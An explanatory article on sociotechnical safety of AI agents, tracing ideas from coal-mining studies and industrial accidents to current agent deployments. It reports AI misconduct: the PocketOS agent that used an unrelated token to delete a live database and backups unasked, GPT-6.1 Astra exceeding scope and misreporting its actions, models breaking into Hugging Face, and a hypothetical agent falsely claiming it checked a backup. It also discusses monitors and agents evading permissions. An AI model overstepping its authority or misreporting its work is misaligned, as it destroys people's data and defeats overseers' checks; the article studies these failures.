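# Sociotechnical approaches to the safety of AI agents

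## AI agents and the idea of a sociotechnical system

A sociotechnical approach to the safety of AI agents looks for the causes of failure, and ways to prevent it, in the people, permissions, procedures and organisations around an agent as well as in its underlying model. The word "sociotechnical" comes from research in British coal mines around 1950. Most of the approach's ideas about accidents come from later work on power stations, chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft, and predate the language models to which people now apply them.

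### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It plans and carries out a task in several steps, with some freedom to decide how. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems "agentic AI" and reserves "AI agent" for older programs that perform specific tasks from set instructions, though everyday usage mostly ignores this distinction. The paper divides the technology into perception, cognition, planning, execution and memory.

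Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an AI agent to remove the test accounts left in the customer database after last month's trial. Software around the model passes it this request and a description of the available tools. The model produces a plan to find the accounts, count them, delete them and check that they are gone. It then produces a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here the call requests a search for every account with an email address at the shop's own domain. The model produces only text, so a separate program reads the message, runs the search and returns the result, say 412 accounts. The model then produces its next step from the earlier text and this result.

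Nobody told the agent how to recognise a test account. If some of the shop's employees also buy things there with their work addresses, some of the 412 accounts belong to real customers. Before the next tool call, which deletes the accounts, the software may show the programmer an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow the agent's next action. If the programmer accepts, the database removes the accounts, the agent runs its check and the programmer gets a message that the job is complete.

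Much besides the model affects how this ends. The tools determine what the agent can reach, and the permissions determine what it may do there. Its login might give it access to a practice copy of the database or the live one, and might let it only read records or also delete them. The reviewers are the programmer who answers the prompt and perhaps a colleague who reads the log the next day. The shop may have a policy that two people must agree before anyone deletes live records, but the policy may not cover agents. How useful the backups are depends on where they are stored, how old they are and whether anyone has tried to restore them. All of these are components of the system, as is the model. The companies behind them are the builder, which makes the agent, and the deployer, which puts it to work (here, the shop).

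### Coal mining and the word "sociotechnical"

In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, both at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, published a study of how mechanisation had affected British coal miners. *The Designers’ Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology* (Lund, Johansson and Lööw, 2024) summarises the change. Under the older "hand-got" method, several small groups worked at the coal face. Each group was led by one of its own members, the men in it often had strong ties to each other, and they gained experience of the whole cycle of work. Mechanisation brought the longwall method, which used teams of 40 to 50 men over three shifts. The men worked far apart, each had one specific task, and none could see the whole operation.

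The shifts still depended on one another, because any work one shift left undone caused problems for those that followed. On a typical longwall, one shift undercut the coal and broke it with explosives, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof, and a third moved the conveyor forward for the next cut.

Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalled an industry that men were leaving for factory jobs. Absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%, and disputes were frequent even though employment conditions had improved. Mechanisation had broken the work into one-man tasks and shifted coordination to supervisors, whose methods had become coercive. Lund and colleagues write that productivity fell as a result, whereas Trist writes that it failed to rise in step with mechanisation.

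Evidence from the Haighmoor seam, in the South Yorkshire colliery where Bamforth used to work, suggested that the machinery was not solely to blame. Better roof control had made a shorter coalface possible there, and the miners had revived a practice from before mechanisation, in which small groups swapped roles and shifts and managed themselves with little supervision. Trist found high output, low absence and few accidents. The area's general manager had devised the technical scheme, and the men, with their union's support, had proposed how to staff it. Trist concluded that a technology leaves its owners a choice of how to organise the work, and that economic results and job satisfaction both depend on how well the technology and the organisation fit each other.

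This led to the principle of joint optimisation, which means designing the social and technical parts together and giving them equal weight. In the usual practice, as Trist described it, engineers designed whatever organisation the machines seemed to require, and managers later made up for the harm to workers with better pay or friendlier supervision. A sociotechnical system is people, technology, tasks and organisation considered together, because each changes how the others behave.

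Tavistock researchers later tested the idea quantitatively. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised part of their 1963 book, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid separately for its own task. On the other, 41 men worked as one team, shared one payment, and rotated among tasks and shifts under their own scheme.

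On the conventional face, the cuttermen, whose pay depended on the yards they cut, did not mind leaving coal for the next group to dig out. Men on that face spent a quarter of all working time on extra work that one group had made for another. They missed 20.0% of possible shifts, compared with 8.2% on the shared face, and accidents accounted for 6.8% of shifts, compared with 3.2% on the shared face. The conventional face produced 67% of its estimated potential and the shared face 95%, before allowing for the conventional face's poorer haulage.

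These differences are large, but they come from two faces that the researchers picked as the most extreme forms of organisation they had met. The men on the shared face had organised themselves, and their pay scheme also differed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from rotation, pay or the men themselves. The accident figure measures shifts lost to injury, and a team that could move an injured man to lighter work might lose fewer shifts from the same number of injuries.

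### Losses, hazards, and the difference between reliability and safety

Trist judged a workplace by its output and the satisfaction of the people in it, while safety engineers start from what must not happen. They define a loss as an outcome that the people concerned regard as unacceptable, and a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. For the online shop, permanently losing customers' records would be a loss. If an agent has permission to delete live records while the only backup is a month old, the shop has a hazard, even though on most days no loss will follow.

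*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews what the AI industry might learn from past disasters and describes safety as an emergent property. Such a property is simple to describe at the level of the whole but awkward or impossible to describe at the level of the system's parts. For example, an inspector could check every car in a traffic jam and find nothing wrong with any of them.

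Reliability, unlike safety, can belong to a single part of a system. A component is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires. A deletion command that always removes exactly the records on its list is reliable, but if the list is wrong, it will destroy the wrong records. An unreliable component can also be safe in some respects. An agent that fails half its tasks on a practice copy, with no route to the live database, poses no danger to the customers' records.

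Boeing's 737 MAX 8 is a more serious example of a part with a good record in an unsafe system. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and, as Kroll and colleagues recount, argued to regulators that its successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in key respects that pilots did not learn about. Two fatal crashes followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. A false sensor reading set off the subsystem in both crashes, so not every part worked. But the subsystem did what its designers had specified, and its record in the tanker could not show how that behavior would affect a different aircraft with different crews.

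### People who watch over automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the role of the operator in an automated industrial plant. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them, but leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Both jobs are harder than they look. A practised operator can move a chemical process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, whereas a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when something is already wrong with the plant. The operator also doesn't know the current state of the process well enough. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand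 would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and there is no time for this in an emergency.

Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A supervisor also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them if it was installed because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can. Bainbridge's remedies included alarms, regular practice on simulators or on the plant itself, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. The last irony is that the most successful automation may require the most spending on operator training, because operators so rarely need to step in. The paper argues from other people's studies and from experience of process plants and flight decks.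 It explains why supervision would be expected to fail but does not estimate how often it does.

A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without checking it enough. For example, a programmer who has approved forty sound requests from an agent may approve the forty-first without reading it. Experimenters measure automation bias by planting wrong advice and counting how many people follow it.

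Safety researchers also often distinguish between work as imagined, which is how procedures say people do a job, and work as done, which is how people actually do it. Bainbridge gives an example. A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them write instrument readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The procedure assumes that operators are checking the readings, when they may only be copying them.

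Written procedures cannot cover every event, so managers rely on operators to fill in what is missing, and the gap between procedures and practice does not always come from slackness. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point into a criticism of the whole profession. It argues that human factors engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability and try to control it through training, procedures, design and automation, even though few of those measures would work if people did not adapt them to circumstances. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) also starts from this everyday variation and examines how ordinary adjustments can combine into harm.

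### How organisations move towards an accident

Adjustment can also move an organisation into a position that nobody chose. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: bankruptcy, a workload people won't accept, and accidents. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to push work towards the accident boundary, which is the hardest of the three to see from inside the organisation.

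A maintenance crew's procedure might require two people to check every valve. One day a colleague is ill, so one person does the check, and nothing goes wrong. Single checks become more common during a busy month, and after a year the manager's schedule assumes them. Each step was sensible at the time. If a valve then fails, an investigator will easily find a broken rule, but that explains little. According to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's paper, he held that people never follow rules to the letter, and that "human error" is largely a product of judging work against the written task. In *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a computer simulation of this account, pressure for better performance produces the drift he described. This shows that the account is coherent, but finding out how often real organisations drift requires observation.

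The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people inside an organisation can come to regard a danger as acceptable. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because a rubber O-ring had failed in the cold to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Kroll and colleagues stress that some people at NASA and its contractors had known of the risk beforehand. Vaughan's 1996 investigation traced the launch to a normalisation of deviance. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but each of those shuttles had returned safely, so the damage gradually came to seem expected rather than a warning. Rasmussen's drift concerns what people do under pressure, while Vaughan's idea concerns what they take as evidence and can apply even to people who follow the rules conscientiously.

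### Accidents as a product of structure, and as failures of control

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, put less weight on anyone's judgement. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are "normal" in some systems, meaning that they result from the system's structure, not that they are frequent. The parts of such a system interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see, and they are tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators reasonably took this to mean that it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling,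 and the loss of water ruined the reactor.

Perrow's view also bears on how people calculate risk. As Kroll and colleagues explain, analysts often multiply the small failure probabilities of individual components and then ignore the tiny product. Suppose that the shop's reviewer misses a bad deletion one time in a hundred, and that the backup is useless one time in a hundred. The product is one in ten thousand, but that figure is correct only if the two failures are independent. The general rule is

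P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where A is the reviewer's miss and B the useless backup. If the deletions that slip past the reviewer are the ones that also erase the backup, because the prompt does not mention where the backup sits, then the second factor is close to 1 and the combined risk close to one in a hundred.

Researchers disagree about whether such interactions are unforeseeable. Perrow thought that if designers had foreseen the path to an accident, they would probably have blocked it. Kroll and colleagues agree, yet they also call it a misconception that disasters arise from inherently unforeseeable interactions, since closer examination shows that people knew of the dangers and did not act. It is hard to hold both positions about the same accident. It is easier to apply them to different accidents, since Perrow's account fits Three Mile Island better while Vaughan's is a better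 fit for *Challenger*.

The engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. A controller is anyone or anything that directs a process, such as an operator, a piece of software, a manager or a regulator. It issues instructions, receives feedback, and relies on some representation of the state of the process. The controllers must together keep the process within certain limits. They can fail because an instruction is wrong or late, feedback is missing, or a controller's representation no longer matches the actual state of the process. A broken component can cause such a failure, but accidents can also happen when no component has broken. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that applies this model before anything has gone wrong.

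The Therac-25, a radiation machine that hospitals used in the 1980s, shows what the model adds to a search for broken parts. Its software had faults, and patients died or suffered injuries. But incidents were reported while the machines were still in use, and in a working system of control, such feedback leads someone to stop and investigate. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on an investigation by Leveson and Clark Turner, attribute what happened to overconfidence in the design's safety and to poor risk assessment by operators and regulators, who ignored or discounted the incidents. Repairing the software would have removed the faults but would not have changed how operators and regulators responded to incidents.

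## The argument that safety belongs to the whole system

Several researchers have turned the lesson of cases like the Therac-25 into a general argument about AI. Applied to AI agents, it has four steps:

1. Harm can arise from the way components interact, even when no component has failed.
2. AI agents multiply these interactions, because they choose their own steps across tools and people.
3. Tests of a model alone therefore cannot show that a deployment is safe.
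4. Safety work must therefore cover people and organisations as well as models.

Both inferences in the argument need checking, since either could fail even if its premises are true. Most people who make the argument write about AI in general, so its implications for agents are partly an extension of their work.

### Who makes the argument

An early version was about fairness. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues described five traps that computer scientists fall into when they consider software apart from its surroundings:

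- The framing trap is to model only the software when the outcome also depends on the people who use it. A risk score for defendants might be equally accurate for two groups and still lead to unequal sentences, if judges follow it for one group and overrule it for the other.
- The portability trap is to move software from one setting to another and assume that it still fits.
- The formalism trap is to replace a contested idea, such as fairness, with a single mathematical definition.
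- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how new software changes the behaviour of the people around it.
- The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer must involve technology.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" already contains much of the later argument about safety. A builder that tests an agent without the person who will approve its actions falls into the framing trap. A deployer that relies on another company's good experience with the same agent falls into the portability trap.

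Lazar and Nelson applied the idea to advanced AI in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They argued that a purely technical research agenda could not deal with the dangers of AI, and they objected to technologists alone deciding which dangers count.

Kroll and colleagues give the fullest recent statement of this argument. They argue that most work on AI safety tries to make components more reliable, sets stricter requirements for them, or adds audits and documents that nobody has shown to reduce harm. They place alignment, which means training a model to behave as its builder intends, in the second group. They think some of this work is necessary but that none of it establishes safety. They trace past disasters to six organisational failings: underestimating risk, rewarding output over caution, working in a constant rush, suppressing bad news, inferring that a system is safe because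 its components are, and pushing responsibility down to operators.

Silicon Valley Bank is their example of suppressed bad news. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would greatly reduce the value of its bonds. The bank responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its depositors started the run that destroyed it.

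Such cases show how an organisation can turn a known danger into a loss. They are weaker evidence that these six failings distinguish dangerous organisations from others, because the search for failings began with disasters. Many companies rush their staff and discourage bad news without having a catastrophe, and nobody has counted them.

### Harm without a broken part

The first step needs only one clear example, and Chernobyl, the one Kroll and colleagues rely on most, is not the best. They say investigators of the 1986 disaster found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure. That reading is generous, because the operators were running the reactor with far fewer control rods in the core than its rules required. The rods also had graphite sections that briefly raised the power as they went in, which most engineers would call a component fault.

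A mid-air collision that they mention in passing illustrates the point better. In July 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems worked correctly, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller who could not see these instructions told the first crew to descend. That crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed its system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Some of the controller's equipment was down for maintenance, but the controller's order contradicted a system that was working correctly, and the rules of the time did not make clear enough which of the two a pilot should follow.

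A component fails only relative to a specification, which complicates the argument for AI agents. If the online shop's agent treats every account with a company email address as a test account, it is unclear whether the agent has failed, because nobody told it how to recognise a test account. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, point out that for agents doing general office work it is hard to specify a correct result or check for one. An investigator can then describe the same accident as a model error or as an interaction between a vague request, a guess and a hurried approval. The first step of the argument is therefore safer if it claims only that harm can arise even when each part does what its maker intended. This is true, but it leaves open how many accidents are of this kind.

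In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025), who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, follows Nancy Leveson in arguing that reliability was a good proxy for safety when broken parts caused most accidents, but no longer is. This claim depends on the share of accidents caused by broken parts, and Dobbe supports it with examples rather than a count.

### What agents add

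Bloomfield and Rushby arrange AI systems along a scale by how much of the work AI does. At one end is a self-driving car that uses AI for perception and surrounds it with conventional software, which engineers can examine line by line. Next come systems for one purpose, such as logistics, then products in which conventional software is little more than a wrapper around a language model, and finally agents that use a computer as an office worker would. They observe that engineers tend to shift along this scale from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", meaning that they stop guarding against the model and start trying to make it trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is backwards, because safeguards matter most where engineers understand the system least.

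Agents are hard to test exhaustively because they can take many routes through a task. An agent that can choose any of five tools at each of six steps has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible routes, while a fixed script has one. A tester cannot try them all, and each may touch a different set of records and colleagues. The number does not measure danger, since most of the routes are harmless and many are effectively the same. The deployer can reduce the number to 3⁶ = 729 by removing two of the tools.

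A new employee with a keyboard has as much freedom as an agent, and offices cope partly because they have had a long time to build procedures around people. An employee who is unsure whether an account is real will usually ask someone, and works slowly enough for a colleague to notice a mistake. The shop wrote its two-person rule for deletions with such employees in mind.

Dobbe also borrows Leveson's phrase "the curse of flexibility". Physical materials limit how complicated a bridge can be, but software can grow until nobody understands what it should or should not do. These are good reasons to expect interactions to cause more trouble when agents are involved. Testing this directly would require comparing agents with scripts or staff on the same work, which none of these authors does.

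### What a test of a model can show

Dobbe was replying to the first *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts and published in January 2025. Its glossary defined a system as AI models combined with other parts, such as interfaces and content filters, but left out the users. It defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that these definitions hide remedies such as training, work procedures or a ban on certain uses.

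Dobbe also uses existing technologies to illustrate the difference between reliability and safety. Facial recognition that works perfectly can help an authority persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation uses them safely because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar point in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster, because the information needed to do so lies outside the conversation. Some of the best defences, such as email providers' filters, are also outside it.

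Kroll and colleagues define a claim of safety as a claim that the system will avoid the defined losses in every state of the system and its environment that the analysts foresaw. Nobody can prove such a claim outright, but one counterexample refutes it. A test of a model alone tries only some inputs, with stand-ins for the tools and usually no colleagues, so passing every test still leaves other states untested. The *International AI Safety Report* concluded that existing assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, and it briefly recommended system safety methods. Dobbe credits the report for this. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether a model's surroundings matter than about how much of the safety work should go into them.

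Tests of a model can still show that a deployment would be *unsafe*. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out more complex tasks without human help. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the model improved on "laziness" but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. The same article cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond a request without asking for directions.

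OpenAI did not have to inspect anyone's backups to reach this decision, because a tendency to exceed instructions and misreport the result would be present at every company that used the model. The claim that "safety is not a property of a model" is therefore too strong. A defensible version is that bad results on a model's tests can be enough to stop a deployment, although good results are never enough to show that it is safe.

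Dangerous abilities also stay with a model wherever it is used, but less completely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with "the right tools and access" it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. What the model can do with this ability depends on its access, which a company can control if it runs the model itself. Once a builder publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it with any tools, and the only way left to improve safety outside the model is to protect potential victims better.

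### When the agent works against its overseers

Safety engineering grew up around parts such as valves, which may stick but won't look for a way around a lock, and around people who, on the whole, did not want accidents. Kroll and colleagues advise analysts to assume that the people running a system act in good faith and judge as well as they can with the information they have. That assumption is sensible for nuclear operators but would be a poor one for an agent that hides what it has done.

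Deception is especially damaging because controllers depend on feedback. Suppose the shop's agent reports that it checked the backup when it did not. The programmer approves the deletion because of that report, so the approval is no longer an independent check, and the programmer is much more likely to miss the agent's errors.

Organisations have some experience with dishonest insiders. A bank does not let the person who requests a payment also approve it, and auditors compare an employee's figures with statements from third parties. The shop could take similar precautions without knowing why an agent misbehaves. It could give the agent a login that cannot delete live records, and have the reviewer read the database's own log instead of the agent's summary.

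OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later. The models' behaviour started the incident, but the delay meant that OpenAI also had a problem with its feedback. OpenAI then paused new training for two weeks, added monitoring of its agents, and isolated its testing environments more strictly.

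This defence is limited because permissions and logs are also software, and an agent that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems might find one in them. As models become more capable, the systems around them become less reliable at containing them, and the models' own tendencies matter more.

Bloomfield and Rushby underrate this point. They call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and conclude by urging engineers to stop attempting it and build systems that use AI safely. Their main reason is that a language model has a huge number of individually rare defects, which training cannot remove one by one. This is a good reason not to rely on alignment, but it doesn't justify abandoning it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend outside checks on everything a model produces and accept that the checker will often have to be another AI. That AI would have rare defects too, possibly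 the same ones, so they ask for checkers that are diverse and demonstrably more reliable than what they monitor. They also call improvements to the model "welcome and necessary", which is easier to defend than their conclusion. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and a guard misses a tenth of those, 0.1% get through. A tenfold improvement in either the agent or the guard cuts this to 0.01%, as long as their errors stay independent.

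### One model in two deployments

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, tried to put the argument into a formula. They began with a standard definition of risk as a list of scenarios,

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩},

where sᵢ is a possible accident, fᵢ its likelihood and cᵢ its consequences. They reviewed standards, textbooks and recent proposals for AI and found no risk expression with an explicit term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. So they added one:

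R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, with STA = f(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org).

STA stands for sociotechnical alignment and ranges from just above 0 to 2. A value below 1 means the parts fit well and reduce risk, a value of 1 means they leave it unchanged, and a value above 1 means they fit badly and increase it. STA_tech reflects, for example, how openly the AI system's task and limits are explained to its users. STA_human reflects the operators' competence and trust, and STA_org reflects the safety culture and training. The function f is not specified, and the multiplication sign stands for "interaction" rather than ordinary multiplication.

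Flehmig and colleagues use the case of a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether escaping gas will become flammable within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. They compared a simple design with one that adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. Under the usual formula, the additions are a gain because they catch errors. With STA included, the gain is no longer certain. If the monitor is poorly explained, or if it contradicts both the AI and an experienced operator, operators may respond worse than they would without it. Flehmig and colleagues assigned no numbers and say that the case does not validate the formula. The case also involves an AI that advises an operator, which is a simpler arrangement than an agent that acts.

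Suppose, using invented figures, that two online shops use the same agent for 100 database clean-ups a year. In an ordinary shop, one clean-up a year permanently destroys customer records, at a cost of £10,000. If risk means expected cost, the baseline is therefore £10,000 a year. Shop A scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 for technology, people and organisation, and shop B scores 1.2, 1.7 and 1.6. Flehmig and colleagues require all three to be well aligned before STA can fall below 1. This rules out a simple average, because scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6 would average 0.8 despite a serious weakness. Using the worst (highest) score instead gives an STA of 0.8 for A and 1.7 for B. If the formula uses ordinary multiplication, the expected costs are £8,000 a year for A and £17,000 for B.

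The same comparison is possible without the new variable, by following a wrong deletion through each shop:

| Invented input | Shop A | Shop B | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-ups a year | 100 | 100 | Count them in the logs |
| Clean-ups in which the agent lists real customers | 2% | 2% | Run the agent repeatedly on a practice copy |
| Wrong lists that the reviewer approves | 30% | 95% | Plant wrong lists and count approvals |
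| Approved wrong deletions that the backup cannot restore | 5% | 90% | Hold restore drills |
| Cost of each permanent loss | £10,000 | £10,000 | Add up refunds and staff time |
| Expected cost a year | £300 | £17,100 | Multiply the rows above |

The expected costs now differ by a factor of 57, although the model is the same. Reproducing them would require an STA of 0.03 for shop A and 1.71 for shop B, but the formula includes no method for deriving those values from an assessment of the staff's training and the company's culture. Someone can test a reviewer's knowledge or survey attitudes to safety, but nobody has shown how to turn the answers into a number between 0 and 2, and Flehmig and colleagues leave that to future work. They also concede that the likelihoods in the traditional expression can already include these influences. If an analyst has estimated those likelihoods for a particular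 shop, multiplying by STA counts the reviewer's effect twice.

The variable is a useful reminder to ask about people. The longer calculation is better for making an estimate, because most of its inputs come from trials that a shop could run in a week. Even the 2% in the table depends on how many employees shop there with their work addresses, as well as on the model.

### From the model to the organisation

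The fourth step is needed because technical safeguards around a model still depend on people's decisions. Much of Bloomfield and Rushby's advice concerns such safeguards, namely runtime monitors, partitions between components, and designs that fail safely. But somebody grants the agent's permissions, and somebody else may widen them when work is busy. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a security audit is if leaders routinely ship products that fail it. GPT-6.1 Astra's test results mattered because OpenAI acted on them. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's safety overview lists an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use. The evaluation can only do so if the company respects the result.

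Programmers may fairly object that nobody competent treats an agent as "mere software", since good software engineering already includes restricted permissions, tested backups and reviews after incidents. Kroll and colleagues largely agree, and offer site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, as a model. It uses an "error budget". A service promised to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the team postpones new features. Managers agree to this rule before they know which launch it will delay, and it is deliberately made hard to override later.

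The objection is right about well-run companies, whose practice is already sociotechnical, but it does not show that the companies now deploying agents work this way. An error budget accounts for losses that the company itself bears, since it loses money and customers during an outage. If an agent harms someone outside the company, that loss is not in any budget unless somebody adds it, and Kroll and colleagues expect that regulation will often be needed for this.

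Even if safety work must cover organisations, a particular organisational measure may still not work. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this, warning against treating a safety culture as something managers can install. They also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic.

A more troubling objection is that no evidence could count against the claim that safety belongs to the whole system, because the system's boundary can always move outwards. Kroll and colleagues include incentives, cultural beliefs and political-economic forces in their definition of an AI system, and they admit that its boundary is hard to define firmly. If better training of the model prevents accidents, a defender of the claim can reply that the model is part of the system. The defender can also blame the surrounding culture when a new review procedure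 prevents no accidents.

Analysts can avoid this by fixing the system's boundary before they look at results. They would name the losses, controllers and measures, then predict that changing a particular measure while keeping the model the same will change the rate of loss. That prediction can fail, and if better models removed most losses while changes to permissions, review and backups made little difference, the argument would still be logically valid but a poor guide to spending.

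### The dispute over catastrophic risk

People who accept the argument for databases and backups disagree sharply about whether it extends to an AI catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from hypothetical future inventions. They think a narrow and influential community has used such scenarios to promote technical fixes, drawing attention away from people whom existing systems harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call the focus on existential risk a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture. They would rather prepare for systems that work with people and are only a little more capable than those of 2025.

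Bloomfield and Rushby give several reasons for setting existential threats aside, some stronger than others. Attention and money are limited, and a hazard analysis needs a specific system, which a scenario about future superintelligence does not supply. Their forecast has held up less well. In October 2025 they wrote that the technology was a long way from real intelligence and that the threats were remote. Within a year OpenAI had a model that met its "Critical" threshold, and other models had broken into an outside company. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that the real defences against an existential threat would lie outside the AI system, which makes small tests and protections built into a model irrelevant. That argument supports applying system thinking to such threats, but it does not justify ignoring them.

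Other researchers have also approached safety as a property of the whole system. Stephen Casper, a researcher who takes the prospect of transformative AI seriously, thinks safety should be treated as an unending institutional struggle rather than a technical alignment problem. In 2023, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed risk-assessment methods from other dangerous industries, including STPA, for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence. Some researchers have since applied STPA to the risk of losing control of AI.

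The four steps don't rule this out. Safety engineers define hazards so that they can act before the first loss, and Kroll and colleagues themselves stress that disasters incubate for years. An agent with wide access, a monitoring team that learns of a breach a week late and a company rushing to release its next model form the kind of system they study. Their objection is strongest as a claim about priorities, and settling it would require comparing the harms at stake.

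## What accident and incident reports show

Much of the support for a sociotechnical approach comes from accidents. One of the best documented accidents involving an AI agent happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The company's founder and its hosting provider both published accounts of the accident.

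### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, dates the event to 24 April, a Friday. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this sequence the next day:

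1. The agent met a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details were not the ones the system expected.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting provider Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
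4. It sent a single deletion command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The API accepted the token and asked for no confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database and its backups, and both disappeared. The deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane.

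Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agreed with Crane about the command and the token but differed on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds, the narrowest limited to a single project, though he conceded that customers could not easily tell which kind they were creating. Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone, but Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had only made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies offsite.

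Neither account is neutral. Crane wrote during an outage and had already contacted lawyers. He said little about PocketOS's part in leaving a token where an agent could read it. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" but admitted that the API had lacked a delay before deletion. ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its report contains no answer from either.

### Two explanations of the same deletion

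One explanation covers only the model's choice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its machine-written entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Much of what the agent did supports this. It went looking for a password when it got stuck, used a token intended for something else, and did not check which database it was about to delete.

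The agent's written "confession" is weaker evidence. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "violated every principle I was given". But a language model explains its behaviour by producing a plausible account from the text in front of it, and that account may not match the actual cause. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", which belong to a tool for tracking versions of code. The deletion was not a git command, so that rule did not literally forbid it.

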